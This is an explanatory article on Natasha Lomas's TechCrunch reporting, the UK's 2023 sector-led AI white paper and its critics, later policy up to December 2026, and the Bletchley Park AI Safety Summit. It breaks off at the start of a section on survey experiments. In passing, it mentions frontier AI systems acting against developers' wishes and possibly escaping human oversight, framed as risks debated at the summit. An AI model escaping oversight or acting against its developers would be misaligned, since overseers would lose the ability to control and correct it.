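# Natasha Lomas's reporting on UK AI policy and the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

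## Who Natasha Lomas is and what she covered

Natasha Lomas is a technology journalist who covered startups and technology policy in Europe for the American news site TechCrunch for more than a decade, until the spring of 2025. Her coverage included British policy on artificial intelligence under Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024. In March 2023 Sunak's government set out a plan to leave AI to the country's existing regulators, without a new law. That November it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Critics mainly complained that the policy suited the AI industry and that ministers were worrying about catastrophes advanced AI might one day cause while doing little about the damage AI systems were already causing.

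### Career and outlook

Lomas has a first-class degree in English from Cambridge, a master's in journalism from Goldsmiths, University of London, and an earlier reporting job at the technology site silicon.com to her name, according to The Org's *Natasha Lomas*, a company directory profile. MWC Barcelona's *Natasha Lomas*, an undated speaker biography for the mobile-industry trade show, adds a staff job at CNET UK, freelance work for The New World, the Guardian and the BBC, and more than two decades of technology reporting.

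Lomas was a senior reporter at TechCrunch, where AI was only one of her subjects. The Org lists her interests as technology policy, privacy and data protection, the social effects of connected devices, and "algorithmic accountability" (roughly, who answers for decisions that software makes). MWC Barcelona also mentions the difficulty of regulating platform power, the hold that large online services have over the people and businesses that depend on them. Most of these subjects concern what companies owe the public. A reporter with that background would probably ask different questions about an AI white paper than one who had spent the decade covering funding rounds.

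When Lomas left TechCrunch, she published a short statement about her work, which Waugh (2025) reprinted in *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage* for the trade publication Press Gazette. She wrote that she was looking for a new home for her "public interest reporting". She said digital technology had spread more widely than ever, but "its impacts continue to be unevenly and even sharply felt", and that this was a large part of why reporting on it was still vital. She had interviewed people about subjects including AI, health technology, climate and fundamental rights.

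The statement is decent evidence of what Lomas thinks technology journalism is for, but weak evidence of what she thought about UK AI policy in 2023. It sounds much like the critics who wanted Sunak's government to pay more attention to people whom AI was already affecting. But she was writing two years later, about her whole career, while looking for a job, and she mentioned neither the white paper nor Bletchley Park.

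She found work quickly. Waugh reported in June 2025 that she had announced a new job as tech editor of Euractiv, a political news site in Brussels, and would also freelance. Her current work is unclear. MWC Barcelona's profile describes her as working at Euractiv. The Org's profile describes her as a freelance journalist and editor and lists the Euractiv post among her previous jobs, but its heading still gives her title as tech editor there. Neither profile is dated. She may have left Euractiv, or she may do both jobs and The Org may have listed them incorrectly.

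### TechCrunch and its readers

Archimedes Ventures founded TechCrunch in 2005, and the site became the best-known publication about technology startups. AOL bought it in 2010 for $25 million. It later passed to Verizon, which sold it to the private equity firm Apollo in 2021 as part of a $5 billion deal that included Yahoo and other media assets. The site is free to read and makes its money from advertising, sponsorship and events, above all an annual conference called Disrupt, where young companies present to investors and the press.

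The founder of Silicon Canals, a European startup news site, worked in technology public relations from 2008 and remembers TechCrunch Europe as "the place to be for founders and investors". Waugh credits the European branch with helping startups to raise money. This was an unusual readership for a policy reporter. Newspaper political correspondents write mostly for voters, whereas many of Lomas's readers would have to follow any new AI rules or had money in companies that would.

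Sunak wanted to reach the same people. On 12 June 2023 he said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would share early versions of new models for research and safety purposes, as Hersey (2023) reported for the regulatory news service MLex in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models*. He also promoted Britain as an attractive and safe place for AI investment and announced the launch of HSBC Innovation Banking, a service for technology and life-sciences businesses. Founders had reason to care about both the safety news and the sales pitch, so a reporter writing for them had to work out how the two fitted together.

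TechCrunch makes money from advertising and events in the industry it covers, which could bias its reporting. Romain Dillet, who reported on French startups for the site for 13 years, addressed this worry indirectly when he left. He called the staff technology enthusiasts who happened to be reporters, and said that they had covered the industry with "the right dose of skepticism". He was describing his own newsroom, so his view is limited evidence. Still, the business model does not prevent reporters from covering industry-sceptical think tanks, and in July 2023 Lomas reported on one of the more critical assessments of the government's plan.

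TechCrunch's stories about British AI policy probably reached more readers outside the UK than in it. According to Waugh, the analytics firm Similarweb attributed 58% of the site's roughly 10.5 million visits in May 2025 to the United States and 5% to the UK. The split may have been different in 2023, when the site still had its European reporters.

TechCrunch's European operation ended in 2025. Regent LP, an American private equity firm, bought TechCrunch from Yahoo in March, and around ten people in the UK and the rest of Europe lost their jobs. TechCrunch's Connie Loizos had written at the time of the sale that the deal was meant to cause minimal disruption. *TechCrunch shuts European operations* (Roush, 2025), citing the startup publication Sifted, quotes a blunter post by Dillet, who wrote that the new owners "thought international startup coverage wasn't essential" and that he strongly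 disagreed. Mike Butcher, the editor-at-large, who had worked there for 18 years, wrote that he and his European colleagues had unexpectedly become redundant. Lomas was one of several who left that spring. She did not complain about the new owners in the statement Press Gazette published.

### The UK stories on record

Indexes list two TechCrunch stories by Lomas on UK AI policy from this period. In July 2023 she covered a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London that studies the social effects of data and AI. The institute's summary, *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), came out on 18 July and has 18 recommendations for strengthening the government's plan. In February 2024 Lomas covered the government's announcement of more than £100 million in AI funding. This was separate from the £100 million that ministers had promised ten months earlier for a taskforce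 on large AI models.

The two stories above must be a small fraction of what Lomas wrote. Dillet counted 3,500 articles in his 13 years at TechCrunch, and Ingrid Lunden, an editor and writer in London, counted more than 6,500 in hers. Lomas may well have also written about the white paper's launch and the summit, but only these two stories are confirmed as hers. This account is based on the record of her articles rather than their text, which leaves no basis for judging their tone or argument.

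Lomas did not write every TechCrunch article on the subject. Lunden, for example, wrote the site's guide to who was attending Bletchley Park. Paul Sawers, a senior writer, also worked from London, and the site had other reporters in Europe and the United States. Readers can therefore learn little about Lomas in particular from TechCrunch's summit coverage as a whole.

Her two subjects at least come from useful points in the story. One was an outside critique, published while the government still had time to change course before the summit. The other was a spending announcement from the month when ministers formally responded to the public consultation on the white paper. An editor may have assigned either topic, and neither shows whose side she took, if she took one.

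### The vocabulary of the policy

In the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a document setting out policy proposals, the UK government called for sector-led regulation. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an article in the journal Internet Policy Review, uses this term to mean relying on existing regulators to address the risks within their remits. There would be no dedicated AI regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, would look at AI in consumer lending, and the Information Commissioner's Office would look at AI that processes personal data.

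The plan was also non-statutory, meaning that the government would ask regulators to apply a set of principles but would not, at first, put them into law. Center for Data Innovation's *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023) describes guidelines for regulators coming first, with statutory action only when necessary. A regulator short of staff or legal powers could fully agree with the principles and still do very little to apply them.

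OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the sector-led arrangement look weaker. ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and that companies can adapt to many tasks. A bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency can all use the same model, so different regulators oversee different uses and nobody is clearly responsible for the model itself.

The summit's chosen subject was "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), describes how the phrase spread during 2023 among people who wanted rules for models that might have dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyber or biological attacks. Markus Anderljung took part in that debate himself, as first author of the 2023 paper from which the history takes its definition.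 Which models count as frontier AI changes as the technology advances. European Union lawmakers set a fixed threshold for a similar category, initially placing special duties on models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Only a handful of models met that threshold when the lawmakers proposed it.

Critics of the summit contrasted frontier risks with present harms, meaning damage from AI systems already in use, such as biased hiring decisions or misinformation. The two overlap, because a frontier model is usually also a product people already use. Some critics went further and spoke of regulatory capture, which happens when a regulator or a policy comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. That is a more serious charge than being friendly to business, since a government can want companies to grow and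 still make rules they dislike.

### From the white paper to the summit

Sunak became prime minister after Liz Truss's 49 days in office. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks later and had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. The government was looking for economic growth.

- 29 March 2023: The government publishes the white paper. At about the same time the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4.
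- April 2023: Ministers commit £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the group that had organised Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The date comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, releases a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorse it, and all three meet Sunak that month.
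- June 2023: Sunak announces the summit.
- July 2023: The Ada Lovelace Institute publishes its assessment of the white paper, and Lomas reports on it.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: The summit takes place, on the dates given in Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The government turns its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
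- February 2024: The government responds to the consultation on the white paper and keeps the sector-led approach for the time being. Lomas reports on the funding of more than £100 million.

In the spring of 2023 the government wanted the taskforce to secure "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI capacity under British control, and to get safe and reliable models into wide use. Ritchie and colleagues recount that by the time of the summit, ministers had moved it towards safety and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its new head was Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the letter calling for a pause.

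A House of Lords committee had already suggested in 2018 that Britain hold a summit in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of AI. The committee thought the technology's real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligent machines.

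## Leaving AI to existing regulators: the 2023 white paper and its critics

Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March 2023. She wanted existing regulators to apply five principles to AI within their own remits:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems work reliably, and the people responsible for them keep checking for risks.
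- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** People can find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness:** AI systems do not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** Someone identifiable answers for the system at each stage, from design to use.
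- **Contestability and redress:** People can challenge a harmful decision "where appropriate".

The principles were non-statutory, and at first each regulator could decide how much weight to give them. Ministers expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. They would drop this plan if their monitoring showed that the duty was unnecessary.

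A central government team would support the regulators. It would track AI risks across the economy, watch for new technology, check whether the framework was working, educate businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those of other countries. It would also help run a "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help companies bring new products to market. The UK government thought a new AI regulator would cause "complexity and confusion". It described AI by two features instead of giving it a legal definition: adaptivity (the system learns patterns from data, so its reasoning can be hard to explain) and autonomy (it can make decisions without ongoing human control, so it can be hard to say who is responsible).

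The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sorts uses of AI by risk. The Act, still a draft in March 2023, became law in 2024. It bans a few uses and attaches detailed duties to listed high-risk ones, including software that filters job applications. Developers of such software must manage its risks, check the training data, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it, or face fines. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. British ministers wanted regulators to judge each use by its likely results, and refused to "assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies".

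### The government's argument, tried on a hiring tool

The case for the British model has three premises:

1. The risk of an AI system depends on what people use it for.
2. Existing regulators understand those uses better than a new AI regulator would.
3. Legislating early would burden businesses and hold back innovation.

If all of that is right, it makes sense to give regulators principles and wait before legislating. Donelan's foreword makes the same argument more briefly, and Sunak repeated the point about haste shortly before the summit.

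Suppose a clothing chain gets 5,000 applications for 100 jobs and buys a tool that scores CVs. The developer trained the tool on records of people employers hired in the past. The tool rejects everyone who scores below a cut-off, and no recruiter reads those applications. One of the rejected applicants is a woman who spent four years at home with her children.

The premise about context holds up fairly well here. Donelan's own example was a chatbot, which is much less risky when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. Similarly, a language model that tidies up meeting notes can do little damage, whereas one that ranks CVs can keep people from getting jobs. But the tool's bias against career gaps came from its training data, before the chain bought the software, and every other employer that buys the tool gets the same flaw. Considering context helps a regulator judge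 how much such a flaw matters, but doesn't help it reach the company that can fix the flaw.

The premise about expertise is weaker here, because recruitment has no regulator of its own. Two bodies could act against the chain, but neither specialises in hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. It can demand information, audit how the chain handles applicants' data, order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010, which covers discrimination. It can investigate a suspected breach, issue a notice requiring changes and help someone bring a case, but it cannot impose fines.

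The chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, made a similar observation when both bodies gave evidence alongside the communications regulator Ofcom, noting that all three had remits that included AI but none focused exclusively on it. At least 13 regulators are in that position, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for an AI law, thinks the number is itself a problem. In *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now*, he wrote that many regulators without AI expertise "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". That is too harsh on the ICO, which in 2021 published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on explaining AI decisions, but it is a fairer description of the smaller regulators.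 Ministers admitted in the white paper that some regulators had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise.

The rejected applicant could ask the chain for the data it held about her. Under the law as it stood in 2023, she could also contest a significant decision that software had made alone and ask for a person to review it. But if a recruiter had glanced at the scores before rejecting her, the chain could argue that the software had not decided alone. She could complain to the ICO, which cannot award compensation. Or she could take the chain to an employment tribunal, usually within three months, and argue that marking people down for career gaps puts women at a disadvantage without good reason.

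She might well succeed by that last route, but she would first have to know that the tool existed. She would then have to show a pattern across thousands of applicants, having seen only her own rejection. The UK government expected regulators to clarify the existing routes for people like her, but said its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

The government's evidence about innovation came mostly from what companies had told it. Most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people, and ministers worried that firms of that size could not afford both complex compliance and new products. That worry is plausible, but companies had also complained that the absence of AI rules across sectors was creating uncertainty, and ministers acknowledged that product safety law had led to more innovation in safer products. A law requiring the developer of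 the hiring tool to test it for bias would cost the developer money, but it would spare each customer from running its own tests, which small employers have little idea how to do.

The premise is stronger as a claim about timing. ChatGPT was four months old when the white paper came out, and a detailed law on CV-scoring software written that spring might have missed the general-purpose chatbots that recruiters could use for the same job. That is a decent reason to keep a law general, but a much weaker reason to leave the principles optional, since a duty on regulators to apply them would directly cost businesses very little.

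### The Ada Lovelace Institute's three tests

The fullest early critique was a July 2023 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which Lomas covered for TechCrunch. The institute looked for people and uses of AI that the government's plans would miss. It commissioned lawyers to analyse what existing legislation offers people affected by AI-assisted decisions, and drew on a nationally representative survey of British attitudes to AI that it had run with the Alan Turing Institute. It then judged the plans by three tests it called coverage, capability and urgency.

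Coverage means whether protection reaches every part of the economy. The institute said that regulators do not monitor recruitment and employment comprehensively, even within regulated sectors. Education, policing, benefits administration and most of retail had similar gaps. The clothing chain's tool falls into two of these gaps. The institute asked ministers to explain how the principles would work where no regulator was clearly in charge, and to review people's legal rights and add to them where necessary. It also proposed a pilot "AI ombudsman", a single office to take up individuals' complaints. It pointed out that companies would get a sandbox and an advisory service, while people harmed by AI would get nothing equivalent.

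Capability is about whether regulators have the powers and money to do the job. The institute wanted a legal duty to apply the principles, but it thought the "due regard" duty that ministers had in mind was too weak, because a regulator could comply by simply stating that it had considered them. It therefore wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set measures. It also recommended that the government look into common powers for all regulators, including powers over developers before a product reaches the market. It wanted the government to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm, since developers might otherwise use their contracts to push the risk onto smaller firms. It noted that annual funding for regulation in fields such as civil aviation and medicines runs to tens of millions of pounds or more, and argued that AI would need something similar.

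On urgency, the institute warned that foundation models were spreading so quickly that existing harms could grow before regulators were organised. It asked for parliamentary time for legislation on these models and for mandatory reporting by their developers. It also wanted the coming summit to define "AI safety" broadly.

The briefing's claims about gaps are easy to check against the law, and they mostly hold. It gives less evidence of how often people fall into those gaps. It doesn't count the applicants turned away by biased tools, which would be very hard to do because most applicants never learn that software scored them. The institute also campaigns for stronger rules, so its finding that they are needed is unsurprising, but its point about recruitment doesn't depend on that position.

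The institute objected most sharply to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, through which ministers were loosening some of the existing law they were asking regulators to use to protect people. Relying on existing law and relaxing it are harder to defend together in the same year than separately. The institute objected to three changes in particular. Organisations would have to follow most of the accountability rules only for "high-risk" uses of personal data, decisions by software alone would become easier to justify, and the ICO would lose some of its freedom to issue guidance independently of ministers. These changes are serious for the rejected applicant because data protection law gave her the right to ask for a human review, and the ICO was the regulator best equipped to help her.

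Others reached similar conclusions. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called it "toothless exhortation" to ask regulators to follow principles without obliging them to. Academics at the University of Bristol Law School told the government's consultation that the plan amounted to active deregulation, and that ministers had not mapped which regulators had which powers. The second complaint is damaging because listing existing powers is a basic first step for a plan that relies on them.

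### What defenders can answer

Defenders of the white paper can reasonably argue that existing law already regulated AI in Britain. An employer that discriminates by using software breaks the Equality Act, as it would if it discriminated without software. The UK government also pointed to data protection, product safety, consumer and financial services law, but conceded that it was unclear how well some of these would work for AI products.

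The white paper's approach also had a respectable history that predated Sunak's government. When a House of Lords committee examined AI in 2017 and 2018, some witnesses said existing laws were sufficient, while others wanted immediate action. The committee concluded that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage, and that existing regulators were best placed to consider what their sectors needed. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the committee, was not necessarily being inconsistent when he took a different position five years later, since the committee wrote before ChatGPT and had limited its advice to that time.

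There is also some evidence that regulation slows the release of AI models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has an AI Act and Britain had no AI law, yet the UK's rate was more than half the EU's, so something besides AI legislation was slowing companies down. Data protection law may be one reason, and some companies may also launch at home first.

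The best argument for the white paper's approach may be that a new act without a budget would not do much for the woman with the career gap. Regulators warned MPs and peers in February 2026 that legal powers alone would not deal with the harms of AI, and Computer Weekly reported that they needed more funding and closer cooperation. But the lack of funding also weakens the white paper's approach, which relies on these same regulators.

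### From the 2024 response to December 2026

Sunak's government replied to the consultation in February 2024 and kept the model. It asked leading regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April and postponed any decision on the legal duty. But it accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models might one day need binding rules. Lomas reported on the funding of more than £100 million, of which about £90 million went to research hubs and a partnership with the United States, and £10 million was for regulators' skills and tools. Lord Holmes counts thirteen regulators that the government asked for AI strategies that year. Splitting the £10 million evenly would have given each of them about £770,000, far less than the tens of millions a year that the Ada Lovelace Institute had in mind.

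The data bill lapsed that May, when Sunak called a general election before Parliament had passed it. Labour won and brought in a replacement, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. The new government dropped the weaker accountability rules and the ministerial controls over the ICO's guidance, but kept the looser rules on automated decisions. Employers now have more freedom to let software decide alone, except where it uses especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, and they must still tell applicants about the decision and let them contest it. One change helps rejected applicants, because the Act treats a decision as automated unless a person was *meaningfully* involved, so a recruiter's glance at the scores should no longer be enough to make the decision count as human.

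Labour had also promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, mentioned such legislation but did not include a bill. A witness later complained, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that the consultation on the promised bill was running late. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which the witness expected to be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT. Even if kept in full, the promise would have done little about hiring software, since most companies that sell it do not train frontier models.

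Lord Holmes tried to fill the gap himself with a private member's bill to create an AI authority, introduced in November 2023. It fell at the election, and he introduced it again in 2025. Such bills seldom become law without government support. In June 2026 he was still asking ministers in the Lords about the case for a cross-sector AI bill, in a debate recorded on the website Parallel Parliament (2026).

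The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the most direct challenge to the 2023 model in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. After ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the cross-party committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused". Its examples included software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It also thought that powerful developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations using their systems, which had also worried the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023.

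The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted an AI bill with graded levels of risk, bans on some uses and prior approval for others. This was much closer to the EU's approach than to the white paper's. The committee also wanted the single regulator that ministers had rejected. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), added that regulators lacked the power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. Developers' dealings with the AI Security Institute, as the AISI is now called, were voluntary.

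Ministers made no commitment. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to another committee's chair on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, an article for the news site openDemocracy, that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

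The government then proposed amending a cyber security bill rather than introducing an AI bill. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could better protect essential services. They put forward an amendment on 19 October, with detailed regulations and a consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith explains that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or a data centre could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing, wherever in the world it is. Smith objected that Parliament would have about a day to scrutinise these changes.

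These would be stronger powers over developers than anything in the white paper. But they concern cyber security, so they probably wouldn't cover a clothing chain's hiring software.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, among them the lack of any legal power to examine models, compulsory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous activity, and liability and redress. The government answered the human rights committee on 20 November by stressing the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, the same position the white paper had taken three and a half years earlier under a different governing party. On 1 December, the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) accused ministers of a "continued failure" to protect human rights from AI. The signatories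 also complained that the reply to the human rights committee, due on 14 November, had not appeared, so they had probably written the letter before it did.

At the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) session on 30 November, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed that countries agree on human control of AI, openness from developers about risks, and independent checks on how developers manage those risks. He hopes for an agreement at the November 2027 summit of the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair that year. Asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). As of 2 December 2026 the government had no timetable for a bill.

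The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued for the opposite order in 2023. It thought international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer without strong domestic rules behind them. Burnham's order is easier to defend for the most advanced models, since Britain depends on foreign developers and has limited power over them on its own. There seems to be little reason for the hiring tool to wait for the G20, because Parliament can at any time require British employers to tell applicants that software is scoring them.

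## What "AI safety" meant at Bletchley Park: frontier risks and present harms

People who argued about the Bletchley Park summit often meant different things by "AI safety". Some meant preventing severe harm from the most capable models, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to help design a biological weapon, or a system acting against its developers' wishes. Others meant preventing any harm from AI in use, including bias in the clothing chain's hiring tool.

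The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), uses both meanings. It first defines AI safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", including psychological and economic harms, whether to one person or the whole world. It then narrows the summit to two risks from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials thought misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were better left to other international bodies and to each country's own policies, which in Britain meant the white paper.

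A two-day meeting can't cover everything, and bodies such as the Council of Europe were already working on AI and human rights. But leaving discrimination to others only worked if the white paper dealt with it, and the white paper had offered rejected job applicants no new rights.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute also objected to the word "frontier", calling it "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was partly right. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) counted the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as frontier AI, so the chatbots people were already using were in scope. But the definition depended on how capable a model was, so simple software for scoring CVs would fall outside it however many applicants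 the software rejected.

### What the countries signed

On the first day of the summit, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They called fairness, bias, privacy and several related issues "critically important" and said addressing them was urgent.

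The countries then turned to frontier models, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most worried about cyber security and biotechnology, and didn't mention extinction.

The signatories took "AI safety" to mean mainly frontier risks, as the agenda near the end of the Bletchley Declaration shows most clearly. It has two parts: building a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and developing national policies on them, including safety tests and more openness from developers. On everyday harms, the signatories mostly welcomed work under way elsewhere.

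The discussions were broader than the agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects summaries from the chairs of eight roundtables. Three discussed the dangers of frontier AI (misuse, unexpected leaps in ability and loss of control), one discussed AI's effects on society, and four discussed what developers, governments, the international community and scientists should do.

The groups on frontier dangers made more cautious claims than critics sometimes implied. The misuse group thought the best models of 2023 made attacks only "slightly easier" for unskilled people. The group on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, and that nobody knew whether developers could ever build systems able to escape human oversight, but it still raised the possibility of pausing some development. The group on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford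 University, used the strongest language about existing frontier AI, calling it an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality.

The UK government tried to reconcile these views in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It reported that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, but thought that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive". Participants also wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, but the summit's results didn't give the two equal weight.

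### What the summit produced

Getting both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration was a diplomatic success. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from an American think tank, lists nine countries at the summit, including China, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, three established groups working on AI. New Zealand joined the Declaration in October 2024.

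China did not take part in the testing agreement the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists ten countries and the European Union, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They agreed to work together on testing new models for national security, safety and societal risks, before and after release. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies to judge the safety of their own models, but the change was modest because the companies were cooperating voluntarily.

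Britain contributed to the testing through the AI Safety Institute, the taskforce's successor. According to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement made a week after the summit, the institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Its stated remit therefore covered both present harms and frontier risks. When it became the AI Security Institute, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

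The countries also supported a "State of the Science" report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. The full version, published in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, covers biological attacks and loss of control, but also biased decisions, privacy and jobs. Although the commission was to study frontier AI, the report's idea of safety is close to the one the critics wanted.

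South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit. India hosted one in 2026, and Switzerland is due to host another in 2027. None of these later summits has "safety" in its name.

Several participants wanted to turn companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Others suggested that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise. The summit adopted neither proposal.

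### The argument that frontier risks were a distraction

The critics argued that severe frontier risks were speculative in 2023, while AI was already harming people. Because governments have limited attention and money to spend on AI, they said, a summit about frontier risks took some of both away from those people.

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, mainly argued that the summit's focus was speculative. He said the summit was largely about "models that don't exist yet", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*. He also gave ministers some credit for widening its scope over the summer to include misinformation that could damage democracy.

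He and a colleague had made the argument at greater length in September. *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023) sorted AI harms into four kinds: accidents, misuse, harms in the supply chain (such as poor working conditions) and changes to society (such as concentrated economic power). They thought safety should cover all four, much as people expect it to cover many different things in medicines, food and air travel. If governments defined safety by extreme risks alone, they would leave every existing system outside international rules, despite strong evidence that some were already doing harm.

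Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, was milder. He told PoliticsHome that attention to global frontier risks should not detract from domestic problems such as bias and misinformation. He asked ministers to publish a "gaps analysis" showing where existing regulation was not enough.

The civil society open letter of 30 October 2023 was much angrier. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which both campaign on data and digital rights. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They called the summit "a missed opportunity" and said it was too focused on "remote 'existential risks'". Their examples of present harms were "being fired from your job by algorithm",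 lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and discredited predictive policing. They also objected to the influence of the companies building frontier models.

A House of Lords committee later took a position between the critics and the government. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the peers thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but they could not rule out catastrophe.

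### Whether the two concerns compete

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attended the first day at Bletchley Park and defended the summit in an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government. He argued that governments had let the internet grow without discussing security early on, and that people were still suffering cyber attacks as a result. He thought it fair to compare the summit with no meeting at all, because it had not displaced a better one planned by another country.

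However, Martin accepted much of the critics' point about attention. He recalled that governments had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws behind data theft and disrupted public services. He worried that hype about extinction could waste effort in the same way. He defended holding the summit but thought Sunak's message had faltered on existential risk.

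Others, including some of the summit's main critics, did not think a government had to choose between addressing frontier risks and present harms. Davies and Birtwistle wrote that this "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release and clear responsibility for developers would help with many kinds of risk. The signatories of the open letter also thought that dealing with current harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

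This is most convincing for legal powers. If a regulator could demand access to a model before release, it could use that power on software that scores CVs as well as on a chatbot that might help with cyber attacks. The tests overlap less. Testing whether a model can help design a weapon won't show whether an employer's software marks down women with career gaps, and the people who know how to test for one may know little about the other. A government can build shared institutions for both, but it still has to pay for two sets of experts.

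### Experiments with extinction headlines

One version of the distraction claim is that people who read that AI might destroy humanity may stop caring about biased software. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The February and June 2024 studies recruited 3,000 and 4,800 Americans respectively, and the May study recruited 1,500 people each from Britain and the United States.

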